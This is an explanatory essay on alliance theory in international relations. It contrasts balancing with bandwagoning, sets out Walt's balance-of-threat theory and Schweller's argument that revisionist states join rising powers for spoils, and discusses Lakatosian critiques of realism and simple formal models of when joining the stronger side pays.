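# Bandwagoning for profit and the formation of revisionist coalitions

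## Balancing, bandwagoning and revisionist states

In international relations, bandwagoning means joining the stronger, rising or winning side in a conflict, whatever the motive. The usual alternative is balancing, in which a state arms itself or finds allies against the stronger or more threatening side. Most scholars have treated balancing as the normal behaviour of states and bandwagoning as something that frightened or helpless states do. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) argues instead that many states join a rising power without being threatened, because they expect a share of its gains. These spoils might be territory, money, arms or access to something valuable. A revisionist coalition forms when states that want to overturn the existing order gather around a strong leader in return for such spoils, as several did around Nazi Germany.

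The term "bandwagoning" comes from everyday politics, where people back whoever looks likely to win. Quincy Wright applied it to states in *A Study of War* (1942), and Kenneth Waltz made it standard in 1979. Scholars have argued ever since about how often states bandwagon, and much of the argument is about what the term covers.

### Why the answer matters

In 1947, while the Greek government was fighting a communist insurgency, US Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned that if Greece fell under Soviet influence, the effects would spread to Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe. He compared Greece to a rotten apple in a barrel. If governments do drift toward whoever is winning, his warning was sound. Even if Greece mattered little in itself, defending it might be worth a major effort, because each Soviet gain would make the next one easier.

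If governments balance instead of bandwagoning, a communist victory in Greece would have alarmed the Italians and the French, who would have armed faster and worked together more closely. Because conquest would provoke opposition, the United States could limit its involvement to places where it had vital interests. Intervening everywhere might even backfire by uniting local states against it. Neither prediction was tested, because the United States sent aid and the Greek government won. Acheson's apple analogy also mixes two processes. A government may choose to side with the Soviet Union because it looks like the winner, or a communist movement may take power at home, which is not a state's choice of ally.

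American officials mostly kept to Acheson's view. In *The Origins of Alliances*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (1987) cites a 1953 National Security Council paper's prediction that allies who doubted American will "would be strongly tempted to adopt a neutralist position". Walt thought such fears were exaggerated and concluded that keeping the United States secure was a fairly light burden.

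Expanding states have to guess how other states will respond to them, and Walt gives examples of bad guesses. German leaders before the First World War dismissed the possibility that France or Britain would align with Russia, then helped cause both alignments by their own conduct. Japan's leaders expected their alliance with Germany and Italy to deter the United States from opposing them in Asia, but it stiffened American resistance.

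The dispute still divides American strategists. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from a group that favours fewer military commitments, contrasts "primacists", who believe that one state's global dominance is stable, with "restrainers", who believe that pursuing it is self-defeating. The restrainers' case depends heavily on the expectation that other states will balance.

### Anarchy and the weaker side

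Theorists of international politics start from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. If one state attacks or cheats another, the victim has no police to call and no court that can enforce a judgment, so each state has to see to its own survival.

Waltz built *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on this condition. The earlier realist Hans Morgenthau thought statesmen always seek more power for its own sake. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz treats power as a means and thinks that a state runs risks by having too little or too much of it. He reasons that a weak state invites attack, while a very strong one frightens others into arming and combining against it.

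Suppose a middling state must choose between two coalitions, one stronger than the other. If it joins the stronger and that side wins, no one is left to restrain the victors, and the state depends on their goodwill. In the weaker coalition, its contribution counts for more and its partners are less able to dominate it afterwards. Waltz therefore expected secondary states to "flock to the weaker side" when they are free to choose. He attached a condition, which Schweller omits when quoting the passage. The weaker coalition must be able to gather enough strength to deter or withstand an attack, since otherwise a state that joins it only shares in its defeat.

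Waltz contrasts balancing between states with the way a political party picks a leader. Once someone looks like the winner, nearly everyone backs that person. Waltz considers this sensible where even the losers can gain something and losing does not endanger anyone's security. On this view, states cannot rely on either condition.

The argument depends on how states rank their aims. In Waltz's theory, they put survival first and seek profit only when survival is assured. Schweller points out that economists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A government with such preferences will refuse a large gain that carries a small risk to its existence, while one that trades risk against gain might accept it. Waltz grants that states would join the stronger side if they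 wanted to maximise their power, but he argues that anarchy pushes them to hold the position they have.

A state can balance without an ally. Defense Priorities distinguishes internal balancing, where a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, where it forms alliances.

### Threat instead of power

The great coalitions of the twentieth century suggest that states do not simply line up against the strongest. According to *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt, 1988), Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia left and the United States joined, the share opposing Germany and Austria reached 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced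 about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet most of the other rich states sided with the United States.

Walt's explanation is that states balance against threats, and that power is only one ingredient of a threat. There are four:

- aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces;
- geographic proximity, since a neighbour can do more harm than an equally strong state across an ocean;
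- offensive capability, since an army equipped to invade is more alarming than the same money spent on fortresses;
- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive a state looks to others.

Balance-of-threat theory explains why Western Europe sided with the United States in 1950, even though it was much stronger than the Soviet Union. The Americans were far away and did not appear bent on conquest, while the Soviet army was stationed in the middle of the continent.

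The coalition figures are stronger evidence against Waltz than for Walt, though. We would also expect a coalition far larger than necessary if the late entrants were joining a likely winner. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish balancing against a threat from bandwagoning.

Perceived intentions are the part of a threat that is hard to measure. Walt admits that the balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but replies that the balance of power is too. In a dispute over the 1930s, Robert Kaufman, one of Walt's critics, argued that Hitler had given ample warning, so the democracies' slow response counts against the theory. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939, when Germany took over what was left of the Czech lands. Schweller finds this answer convincing. Still,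 the dispute shows that the verdict on the theory can depend on how one reads intentions, since the theory fits the democracies' response if the threat became clear in 1938 or 1939 but has trouble explaining it if the threat was clear in 1935.

In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, Walt (1985) gives two reasons why balancing should be more common than bandwagoning, both similar to Waltz's. Allying with a dominant power means trusting in "its continued benevolence", so it is safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their allies. A state also has more influence if it joins the side that needs it more.

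Walt allows for exceptions. Bandwagoning becomes somewhat likelier under any of three conditions:

- The state is weak. It adds little to a defensive coalition, and it may suffer badly for having joined one.
- No credible allies are available, so that resisting means resisting alone.
- The war is nearly decided. Help for the losing side will no longer change the result, and the winners will soon be handing out rewards and punishments.

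Comparative studies of when weak states join the stronger side are relevant to the first two conditions. The third condition covers what scholars call piling on, which means joining the winner once the outcome is largely settled.

### One word, two definitions

Waltz defines bandwagoning as joining the stronger coalition, while Walt defines it as "alignment with the source of danger". These definitions can classify the same event in opposite ways. The Western European states that allied with the United States in 1949 were bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, because they joined the stronger side, but balancing against the Soviet Union by Walt's. Counts of bandwagoning will therefore differ depending on the definition used, even among scholars who agree about the history.

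Walt later narrowed the definition. In the later version, as Schweller quotes it, the bandwagoning state makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates illegitimate acts by its new patron. This is close to capitulation, or joining a threatening power because resistance looks hopeless.

But in 1985 Walt had also named a second motive, that some states join the dominant side in a war to share the spoils. One of his examples was Mussolini's declaration of war on France in 1940. This example fits awkwardly with a definition based on danger, since France was collapsing in June 1940 and Italy was hardly seeking protection from Germany. Schweller's argument that states join for gain starts from this inconsistency.

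Walt tested one kind of inducement, superpower aid, and found that economic and military aid by itself had little effect on which side Middle Eastern states took during the Cold War. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that states can buy allies. It is weaker evidence about whether spoils of war attract them, because a regular shipment of arms is a much smaller prize than a province, and a state can often get arms from the rival supplier.

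Scholars still use the term "bandwagoning" differently. *Soft Balancing, Binding or Bandwagoning*, an article on the Americas, reserves it for responses to a threat and uses "institutional binding" when states cooperate with a dominant power for mutual gain. Dylan Motin's *Bandwagoning in International Relations* (2024) studies the neighbours of China and Russia. According to a review in E-International Relations, Motin instead keeps the single term and divides bandwagoning by degree and purpose into complete alignment, survival accommodation and profit accommodation.

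### What states want

Waltz and Walt mostly have in mind a state with something to protect. Earlier writers had divided states into two kinds, which E.H. Carr called satisfied and dissatisfied powers and Henry Kissinger called status quo and revolutionary powers. The usual terms today are status quo and revisionist states.

A status quo state values what it has more than what it might gain. It may want more, but it will not go to war to get it. A revisionist state values what it covets more than what it has, and will use force to get it. Schweller expresses the difference as *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much a state would sacrifice to extend what it has and *y* is how much it would sacrifice to defend it. A state is status quo if the result is negative and revisionist if it is positive. The size of the result also matters, because a state that would take a border province if the chance arose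 poses a different problem from one that would risk its existence to rule a continent.

Neither label implies that a state is in the right or in the wrong. A government that intends to fight for land it lost in an earlier war is revisionist no matter how good its claim is. Outsiders can't observe *x* and *y* directly, so they have to infer them from speeches, military preparations and past conduct. This is difficult because a revisionist government has good reason to appear satisfied until it is ready to act.

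Anarchy implies different behavior for status quo and revisionist states. In Waltz's theory, a secondary state avoids the stronger coalition because that coalition could do as it liked after winning. A revisionist state may join the stronger coalition for the same reason, since only a side with overwhelming strength can overturn the existing order.

### Staying out of the way

Governments often neither balance nor bandwagon. The historian Paul Schroeder calls one such policy hiding, in which a state stays out of the conflict and hopes that others will leave it alone. Schweller calls it distancing and compares it to the favour Odysseus won from the Cyclops, to be eaten last. The hope is sometimes reasonable, because the aggressor may exhaust itself or be satisfied before it reaches the hiding state. Its conquests may frighten stronger states into action, or its coalition may break up over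 how to divide the burdens and spoils. Its own public may tire of the expense and bring in a friendlier government.

A buck-passing state wants an aggressor stopped but leaves the burden to others, whereas a state in hiding may have no view on who stops it. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), treat buck-passing as one of two opposite errors in a world of several great powers. The other is chain-ganging, where a state ties itself so closely to a reckless ally that it ends up in the ally's war. In the offensive version of buck-passing, which Schweller calls "predatory", a state benefits from another's conquests and leaves most of the fighting to the conqueror.

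Appeasement means making concessions to a threatening state in the hope of satisfying it or turning its attention elsewhere. It overlaps with bandwagoning when the concession is an alliance.

In practice these categories overlap. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany. Schweller asks whether the Soviets were bandwagoning to divert an attack or passing the buck to Britain and France, and suggests that the two goals may have been the same. The pact's secret terms also promised Stalin a large part of Poland, so the pact can be classed as bandwagoning out of fear, buck-passing or bandwagoning for profit, depending on what one thinks Stalin wanted most.

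## Schweller's argument that states join for gain

In 1940, with the Nazi-Soviet pact still in force, the British ambassador Stafford Cripps tried to persuade Stalin that Germany threatened both Britain and the Soviet Union, and that the two should work together to restore the European balance of power. Stalin answered that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would work to prevent its return. He may only have been saying what suited him, but Schweller takes the exchange as a sign that a government with no stake in the existing order has little reason to defend it, a point he thinks balancing theories leave out. In his view, states choose sides mainly by whether their goals fit those of their partners, and less by imbalances of power or threat.

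Schweller argues that states balance to avoid losing what they have and bandwagon to get something they want, whereas Walt and his critics had all treated both as ways of staying safe. Balancing demands large sacrifices, and most governments put it off until they have no choice, while joining a winner usually seems to demand little. A state will balance only when it faces a serious threat, but it can bandwagon without facing any threat.

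If Schweller is right, balancing and bandwagoning are not opposites, and it is misleading to ask which is more common. Schweller says the real opposite of balancing is aggression, because balancing responds to pressure that an aggressor has already applied. The counterpart of bandwagoning for profit is ordinary buck-passing, in which a state leaves others to stop a conquest.

States do not always join the stronger side purely for gain. Schweller accepts that a state may take a share of a conqueror's gains partly to be stronger if the conqueror later turns on it. He also describes states that join the stronger side for safety when neither side threatens them more than the other. The Italians did this early in the War of the Spanish Succession, when they had little attachment to either dynasty and wanted to be with the winner. Walt's definition of bandwagoning, "alignment with the source of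 danger", does not cover this choice, because the danger came from being on the losing side, whichever side that was.

### What Walt's cases could not show

Walt drew his evidence from the Middle East and Southwest Asia after the Second World War. According to Schweller, every state in those regions faced external threats throughout the period. Walt also defined both balancing and bandwagoning as responses to a threat. An unthreatened state could therefore do neither, so his results left out any such state that joined a stronger power for gain.

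Schweller borrows an image from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers to explain why this matters. When a house is on fire, nearly everyone inside runs for the door. From this we learn how people behave in fires, but little about where they would go if they were free to choose. In the same way, we would expect a threatened state to resist unless one of Walt's three exceptions applies. A harder test of balancing theory would be whether states that an aggressor does not directly menace oppose it anyway, for the sake of their long-term security.

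Other scholars left a similar gap. Schweller points out that Christensen and Snyder's account of alliances before the two world wars omits the choices of Austria-Hungary and Turkey before the first and of Italy and Japan before the second. Eric Labs concluded that small states seldom bandwagon, but he acknowledged that he had set aside cases of joining to share in the spoils of conquest. His study left out the small states most likely to join for profit, which are those with claims on a neighbour's land and no particular enemy.

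Schweller calls balance-of-threat theory impressive and thinks it explains well how threatened states respond. He objects when Walt and others turn it into a general law that balancing predominates in international politics, and then draw lessons for American policy from that law.

Schweller does not count how often states bandwagon. His examples run from the Italian Wars of the 1490s to the Gulf War of 1991, and he chose most of them because states joined the stronger side. He has no matching list of states that turned down a share of the gains, so his evidence is biased in the opposite direction from Walt's. He claims only that bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest.

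### Capitulation and the ordinary meaning of the word

In everyday politics, people may join a bandwagon eagerly, or because they see no point in holding out. Schweller argues that Walt's definition covers only those who join reluctantly because they can't win, which is ordinarily called capitulation.

Schweller insists that the distinction matters, because a scholar who takes bandwagoning to mean giving in will look for threats and pressure wherever a state joins a strong power, and will overlook what the strong power offered. He thinks offers work better than threats. At American party conventions, delegates rush to support the likely nominee because a president later gives jobs and favours to early supporters. Allies recruited by force resent their position and desert at the first opportunity.

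Schweller does not keep to this distinction. He cites Turkey in 1945 as an example of joining a war late, but Turkey wanted to stay neutral, and the Allies coerced it into declaring war by barring states that had not done so from the conference to organise the United Nations. He also says that several weak states chose to bandwagon with Hitler in the 1930s, though some of them look much more like states that gave in. If bandwagoning is defined without regard to motive, it includes both capitulation and bandwagoning for profit, and Schweller's disagreement with Walt is about how often each occurs.

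### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

To predict which states will join for gain, Schweller classifies them by what they want. He places each state on a line according to *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much it will sacrifice to extend its values and *y* is how much it will sacrifice to defend them. "Values" here means anything a state prizes, such as territory, status or its political system. Both *x* and *y* run from 0 to some maximum *n*, so *x* − *y* lies between −*n* and *n*. He divides this line into four types of state, each named after an animal.

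| Type | Place on the line | Costs it will bear | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Far below zero | High to defend, low to extend | Balances, or passes the buck if others will do the work |
| Lamb | Below zero, nearer the middle | Low for either | Appeases, hides, or joins what looks like the wave of the future |
| Jackal | Above zero, nearer the middle | High to defend, higher to extend | Follows a stronger power for a share of its gains |
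| Wolf | Far above zero | Far more to extend than to defend | Attacks, accepting great risks |

Lions are mostly the great powers that built the existing order and benefit from it. Wolves find their position so intolerable that they will risk their own existence to change it. Hitler told his commanders in August 1939 that Germany had nothing to lose. A wolf does not bandwagon, because it is the bandwagon that others join. Jackals want more too, but they have possessions worth keeping, which makes them cautious and opportunistic. They usually follow wolves, although they will also follow a lion that is about to win. (The imagery wobbles a little. In the old saying it is the lion that jackals follow, and Schweller at one point calls Nazi Germany a lion, though in his scheme it is plainly a wolf.)

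The formula is less informative than the descriptions around it, because it keeps only the difference between what a state would sacrifice to extend its values and what it would sacrifice to defend them. The predicted behaviour also depends on how much the state cares in total. Suppose we score both sacrifices from 0 to 10. A lamb that scores 1 for extending its values and 2 for defending them has an interest of −1, and so does a state that scores 8 and 9. But the lamb will probably give way under pressure, while the other state will fight hard for what it has.

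Power is also missing from the formula, which measures only what a state is willing to sacrifice. Two contented states could have the same *x* and *y*, but we would expect them to behave differently if one had a large army and the other had almost none. Schweller does account for power when he describes lambs as states that are weak, either because they have few resources or because their societies are divided and their governments lack legitimacy.

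### Four ways of joining

Schweller distinguishes four forms of bandwagoning. In jackal bandwagoning, a state with limited aims follows a more ambitious one to share its conquests. Usually the two agree on spheres of influence, and the follower supports the leader's expansion in return. The follower does not always have to fight. A leader that is already strong enough to win may let other states have unearned gains just for staying out of the opposing coalition. Hitler's gifts of Czechoslovak territory to Hungary were partly of this kind. Jackal bandwagoning makes the system less stable because it strengthens the side that wants to overturn the existing order.

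Some states that pile on at the end of a war want a share of the spoils, and others fear that the victors will punish them for staying out. If the winning coalition is defending the existing order, as the coalition against Iraq was in 1991, piling on makes that order more secure.

States join a "wave of the future" because they believe one side represents where the world is heading. Ideology, charismatic leaders and battlefield victories all help create this belief. Schweller's main example is the appeal of communism to poorer countries during the Cold War, when many governments thought they could profit from it as the Soviets and the Chinese had. He adds that the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, drew more states to the Soviet side than Soviet military pressure ever could, but he gives no evidence for the comparison. The effect on stability depends on the wave, and Schweller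 regards the spread of liberal democracy after 1989 as stabilising.

In the domino effect, an outside event sets off a chain reaction among closely linked countries. Acheson's warning about Greece described such a reaction, and some scholars have explained the spread of wars similarly. Schweller points out that peace might also spread this way. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization reached their accord in 1993, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were reportedly seeking similar arrangements.

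Schweller says the prospect of gain lies behind all four forms of bandwagoning, but his own descriptions don't support this. Fear is one of the two motives he gives for piling on. The domino effect fits even less well, since a revolution is not a state's choice of ally. Jackal bandwagoning best supports his thesis, along with cases of piling on where the latecomer wanted spoils.

### Feedback and the stability of the system

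Balancing works by negative feedback, like a thermostat that turns the heating down when a room gets too warm. Each gain by a rising state provokes more resistance to it. Bandwagoning is positive feedback, which Schweller compares to a ball rolling down a slope. An early success attracts followers, their support makes the next success easier, and that attracts more followers.

Schweller does not think positive feedback is always bad. If the existing order is full of conflict, bandwagoning may move states toward a better one. Whether people fear or welcome it depends on whether they are content with the existing order.

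Schweller calls his theory "balance of interests", and the term has two meanings. For a single state it means the difference between *x* and *y*, and for the international system it means the relative strength of status quo and revisionist states. The system is stable when the status quo states are much stronger. If the revisionists are stronger, it will change, and only the timing, the manner and who benefits remain uncertain. One period could therefore be peaceful and another slide into war even if both had the same number of great powers with the same shares of military strength.

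Schweller illustrates this with Europe after 1815. The great powers were tired of war and all accepted the new settlement, so they managed their disputes together through the Concert of Europe. Balancing returned with the Crimean War in the 1850s, when a revived France no longer accepted the settlement. In 1994 he expected something like the Concert to return, because the major powers seemed to be coming to agree on an acceptable order.

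Russia's later wars against Ukraine count against that forecast. Defenders of the theory can easily explain the wars by saying that Russia was revisionist after all or became so later. But if they can always reclassify a state after it acts, the theory is little help in predicting what states will do.

### Whether interests can be known in advance

If we call Italy a jackal because it joined Germany in 1940, we can't use that label to explain why it joined. The argument would be circular, and no evidence could refute it. Schweller admits that the terms "status quo" and "revisionist" are nebulous and hard to measure. He tightens the definitions by making the use of force the dividing line, which makes the labels clearer but also ties them more closely to the behaviour they are supposed to predict. He offers no way to quantify *x* or *y*.

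Some of his evidence avoids this circular reasoning. In 1936 Hitler told Count Ciano, the Italian foreign minister, that any future change in the balance of power in the Mediterranean must favour Italy. The remark, made four years before Italy entered the war, shows what Germany was offering and what it thought Italy wanted. The list of lambs is less convincing. It includes 1930s France among the states that decided to bandwagon with Hitler, although France declared war on Germany in 1939. That label seems to rest heavily on what happened after the French defeat.

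Other theories in the field have had the same difficulty. Joseph Grieco gave each state a coefficient, *k*, for how much it minds when its partners gain more than it does. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), surveying realist scholarship in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, objected that *k* cannot be observed directly and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried to measure it apart from what states do. They did not make this point about *x* and *y*, but it applies equally there. The concept of power raises the same problem. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, cites William Wohlforth's warning that it is dubious to infer the balance of power from outcomes and then use it to explain them.

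A fair test, one the theory could fail, would have to sort states by ambition before looking at what they did. One could list the countries that had formal claims on a neighbour's territory before a crisis began, leave out those that faced a serious threat, and see whether the rest joined the rising power more often than similar countries without such claims. This would capture only one sort of ambition, and a government may keep up a claim for domestic reasons without meaning to fight for it.

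Even good measurements would not explain why some states are dissatisfied and others are not. Rose complained that Schweller gives too little attention to where revisionism comes from. According to *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?* (Rynning and Ringsmose 2008), Schweller argued in *Deadly Imbalances*, his 1998 book on the Second World War, that he did not need to know why Germany was strongly revisionist. He needed to know only that it was, and that it held a large share of Europe's power. That is reasonable for explaining a past war, but less useful to a government trying to guess which of its neighbours will join the next expanding power.

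Jason Davidson has tried to fill the gap with a general theory of the causes of revisionism. Rynning and Ringsmose doubt that such a theory is possible. They think that what a country wants comes from its particular history and circumstances, and they would rather use types like Schweller's as simplified models to compare with real cases. Jack Donnelly, a critic of realism whom they discuss, argues that anarchy and human nature, to which realists trace conflict, are constant and so cannot explain why some states want more than others. He also does not see how anyone can build a general theory on what states want if that depends on the case.

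### Refining balancing theory or rescuing it

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos observed that scientists can save any theory from awkward evidence by adding an assumption or reinterpreting a term. He therefore proposed judging a whole series of related theories instead of each one alone. A series is progressing if each revision makes a new prediction that turns out to be right, and degenerating if the revisions only explain away results that the earlier version got wrong.

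Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, applied this standard to the work that followed Waltz. Waltz had said that states balance against power. Walt found that they balance against threats instead, and called this a refinement. Schweller then argued that many states join the strong for gain, and presented his theory as closer to the older realism than Waltz's was. Vasquez thought each finding should have counted against realism. He compared the result to a bet of "Heads, I win; tails, you lose," because realists could now claim support whether states balanced against power, balanced against threats, or bandwagoned.

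Vasquez also thought the labels helped hide the change. "Balance of threat" and "balance of interests" sound like small adjustments to the balance of power, but the behaviour they describe is quite different from what Waltz expected. He added that nobody needs realism to know that revisionist states will take rewards when they can, especially at low risk.

Vasquez overstates Schweller's claim when he has him arguing that bandwagoning is more common than balancing. Schweller claimed only that it is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest, and he called the comparison with balancing misleading. Vasquez's larger charge is sound, but it applies only to realism as a family of theories, which can be impossible to refute even if each theory within it can be refuted. It would count against balance-of-interests theory if states with territorial claims and no serious enemies regularly stayed out, or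 joined the weaker side, while a rising power was handing out land. The theory can therefore be tested, provided that researchers identify those states beforehand.

The *American Political Science Review* printed several replies in the same issue, including Schweller's *New Realist Research on Alliances: Refining, Not Refuting, Waltz's Balancing Proposition*. Legro and Moravcsik cite it, along with his 1998 book, for two predictions about the size of coalitions. Revisionist states should prefer a coalition just large enough to win, while status quo states should be comfortable in one of overwhelming strength. Lakatos asked for new predictions of this kind, but only the one about revisionists is new, since Walt had already offered an explanation for the oversized coalitions of the two world wars. It is also the more interesting of the two, and it makes sense if revisionists are after spoils,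 because they would have to share them with each extra member.

Walt (1997) also replied, arguing in *The Progressive Power of Realism* that historians and philosophers of science had largely abandoned Lakatos's model. He accused Vasquez of mistaking healthy disagreement among realists for decay, and of ignoring much of the relevant literature. His point about disagreement is a good one, because rival theories can share a name without harm if their proponents are willing to see them refuted. His objection to Lakatos's model is weaker, because one can ask what evidence would count against realism without it.

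These three objections don't address Schweller's complaint about case selection, and it is unclear whether Walt ever answered it directly. Two years later, Legro and Moravcsik still credited Walt with showing convincingly that alliances serve mainly to balance, without mentioning that his cases excluded states that joined for gain.

Waltz, like Vasquez, was unhappy with his successors. In his reply, which Legro and Moravcsik quote, he complained that Walt had "taken the imaginative application of the theory to be a new one". He regarded the additions as part of applying a theory to a particular case, and did not think they improved the theory.

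### Whether a theory of preferences is still realism

Legro and Moravcsik agree with much of Vasquez's criticism but think that realism can be saved if realists are stricter about what it means. They propose three core assumptions:

- The main actors are unified, rational political groups that live under anarchy.
- Their preferences are fixed and conflict with one another, so that politics among them is bargaining over scarce goods.
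- Material resources decide who prevails in that bargaining, because they determine who can afford to threaten or reward others.

Schweller's theory contradicts the second of these, since its four animals represent states that want different things. It also weakens the third. In *Deadly Imbalances*, Germany becomes one of the great powers that define the system largely because Hitler came to office in 1933 and chose to rearm. Legro and Moravcsik say that this reverses realist reasoning, because Schweller uses what states want to explain how much power they acquire, while realists had used how much power states have to explain what they do.

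Legro and Moravcsik add that such explanations already belong to liberal theories of international relations, which trace what states want to their domestic politics, for example to whether they are democracies. When Schweller does say where ambition comes from, they argue, he points to the peaceful relations among democracies and the aggressiveness of totalitarian dictators, which are liberal explanations. Schweller fits awkwardly even within Rose's broader version of realism, which puts a country's relative material power first.

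Schweller defends his argument by saying that older realists also distinguished satisfied from dissatisfied powers. Legro and Moravcsik reply that he has misread Morgenthau, the most important of these realists. Morgenthau did write about policies of imperialism and of the status quo, but he explained them as responses to shifts in power, such as defeat in war or the weakness of a neighbour, rather than as fixed preferences that some states have and others lack.

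This dispute is partly about what to call Schweller's theory, which has no bearing on whether states join for gain. Legro and Moravcsik describe his account as compelling and creative. But they also disagree with him about how to explain conflict. Both sides accept that survival and anarchy alone cannot explain it, because if every state wanted only to survive, none would have much reason to feel threatened. Schweller complained in 1996 that such a world would be all cops and no robbers. Legro and Moravcsik would assume that the aims of states conflict in general, while Schweller assumes that some states are robbers.

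Letting states' aims vary helps Schweller explain who joins a rising power. If all states had equally conflicting aims, only differences in power and position could explain why some follow an expanding state and others resist it. Schweller can also consider what each state hoped to gain. But his theory needs evidence of those aims, and it has to explain states' choices better than rival theories that also assume aims vary. Legro and Moravcsik note that Schweller tested his theory against Waltz's but not against liberal ones, so his cases cannot show whether a state's regime or domestic politics would have predicted its choice just as well.

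## Formal models of when joining the stronger side pays

A state that wants a share of a conqueror's gains has to decide whether to join early, while the war could go either way, or late, when the conqueror has nearly won. The figures below are only illustrative, and the value of staying out of the war is set at zero.

| | Join early | Join late |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the leader wins | 0.5 | 0.9 |
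| Spoils after a victory | 10 | 4 |
| Loss after a defeat | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of fighting | 4 | 1 |
| Expected value | −2 | 2 |

An early joiner has an even chance of gaining 10, which is worth 5, and an even chance of losing 6, which subtracts 3. Fighting subtracts another 4, so the state expects to end up 2 worse off than if it had stayed out. A late joiner expects to gain 3.6 from spoils, lose 0.6 from the risk of defeat, and lose 1 from fighting, which leaves it 2 better off. Its spoils are much smaller, but it runs little risk of defeat and does little of the fighting.

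To get this state to join early, a leader must make joining early worth more to it than waiting, which is worth 2. An offer of *s* is worth 0.5*s* − 7 to an early joiner, so *s* must be more than 18. An offer of 15 would make joining early slightly better than never joining, but the state would still wait because it expects more from joining late.

The state can also wait too long, because the leader will offer less when the follower's help adds less to its chance of winning. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and an early follower raises the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5. Alone, the leader expects 40. With the follower, it expects half of what remains of the 100 after it hands over the spoils, so it can offer up to 20 without being worse off. An early bargain is therefore possible for spoils worth between 18 and 20. Later in the war, the same follower might raise the chance only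 from 0.86 to 0.9, and the most the leader can offer drops to about 4.4. If the follower would raise the chance only from 0.98 to 0.99, the leader can offer only about 1, which no longer covers the cost of joining.

These limits all follow from the rule that the spoils, multiplied by the chance of having to hand them over, cannot exceed the value of victory multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning.

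### Bandwagoning or hiding

Savic and Shirkey (2017), in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, ask what states do once they have decided not to balance. Their answer draws on a model of balancing in which *N* states face a revisionist challenger. Each state can decide to balance only once and cannot reverse the decision. A state that balances receives

(*n*/*N*)*x* + (*x* − *c*)*δ*ᵗ⁻¹ − *α*(*β* + *γ*)

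The first term is the benefit of common defence, where *n* is the number of states that balance and *x* is what each contributes. All states enjoy this benefit, even those that contribute nothing. The second term is what a state gains from its own defences, minus their cost *c* and a penalty for acting late. The last term is the harm from the challenge, which grows with the challenger's aggressiveness (*α*), its share of power (*β*) and the amount by which its move would shift the balance (*γ*). A state that does not balance receives only the first and last terms.

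With these payoffs, the harm from the challenge is the same whether or not a state balances, so it cancels out when the state compares its two options. The formula shows how large a coalition must be to offset the challenge, but it does not explain why any one state would be more willing to resist a more dangerous challenger.

The challenger in Savic and Shirkey's model is not a player, so it makes no offers and does not react to what the others do. They made this choice to keep a game with many states and several periods manageable, but it means that the model contains no spoils. They therefore base their conclusions about bandwagoning on reasoning from the model's terms, supplemented by factors outside it, rather than on a mathematical result.

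They expect a state that has ruled out balancing to hide when the opposing coalition is strong. The challenger is then less likely to win, so the rewards of joining it are smaller and less certain, and staying out is safer. A bolder challenge makes bandwagoning more likely, because spoils become available only if much of the existing order collapses. Greater aggressiveness has a similar effect up to a point, after which even a revisionist state may fear that the challenger will absorb it. Bandwagoning is also more likely if a state depends on the challenger's trade or is located where no one else can get help to it. Strong international institutions make bandwagoning less likely, partly because they reduce the rewards the challenger can offer.

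A state's own military strength does not favor either bandwagoning or hiding. It helps a bandwagoning state obtain more spoils, and it can also protect a state that hides. But a small state hiding from a great power may prefer to stay weak, since rearming could provoke the attack it hopes to avoid.

Savic and Shirkey consider the distribution of capabilities the most important of these factors, because it affects both who will win and what the winner can deliver. They also think states cope better with uncertainty about a challenger's intentions than with uncertainty about its strength. If states know how strong the challenger is, they can form a large enough coalition and wait to see what the challenger wants. Otherwise, they may doubt that any coalition would work, which makes hiding and bandwagoning more attractive.

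Most of these predictions assume that states have already ruled out balancing. Savic and Shirkey acknowledge that governments more often weigh all the options together. A government still considering balancing may choose it in response to a more aggressive challenger, so the link between aggressiveness and bandwagoning holds only for states that have ruled balancing out. If states could also reverse their decisions, they could move toward the leader gradually and pull back if the war went badly.

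### Which leaders pay the most

According to Savic and Shirkey, expected spoils are smallest when the challenger is either very weak or very strong. A very weak challenger will probably lose and have nothing to distribute, while a very strong one can win without help and has no reason to share the spoils. The most generous offers should therefore come from challengers of moderate strength.

The rule about what a leader can profitably offer supports this, provided that a follower's help matters most when the outcome is in doubt. Suppose again that victory is worth 100. If a follower raises a weak leader's chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.07, the follower's expected spoils cannot exceed 2. The limit is also 2 for a strong leader whose chance rises from 0.93 to 0.95, but it is 10 for a leader whose chance rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

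The curve changes shape if the follower has something that a strong leader needs as much as a weak one does, such as a strait or an oilfield, or if the follower might join the other side. In the earlier example, the leader's chance was 0.4 if the follower stayed out. If the follower would otherwise join the enemy and cut that chance to 0.3, the leader could offer up to 40 instead of 20. This may help explain why Hitler gave Hungary territory when Germany was already strong.

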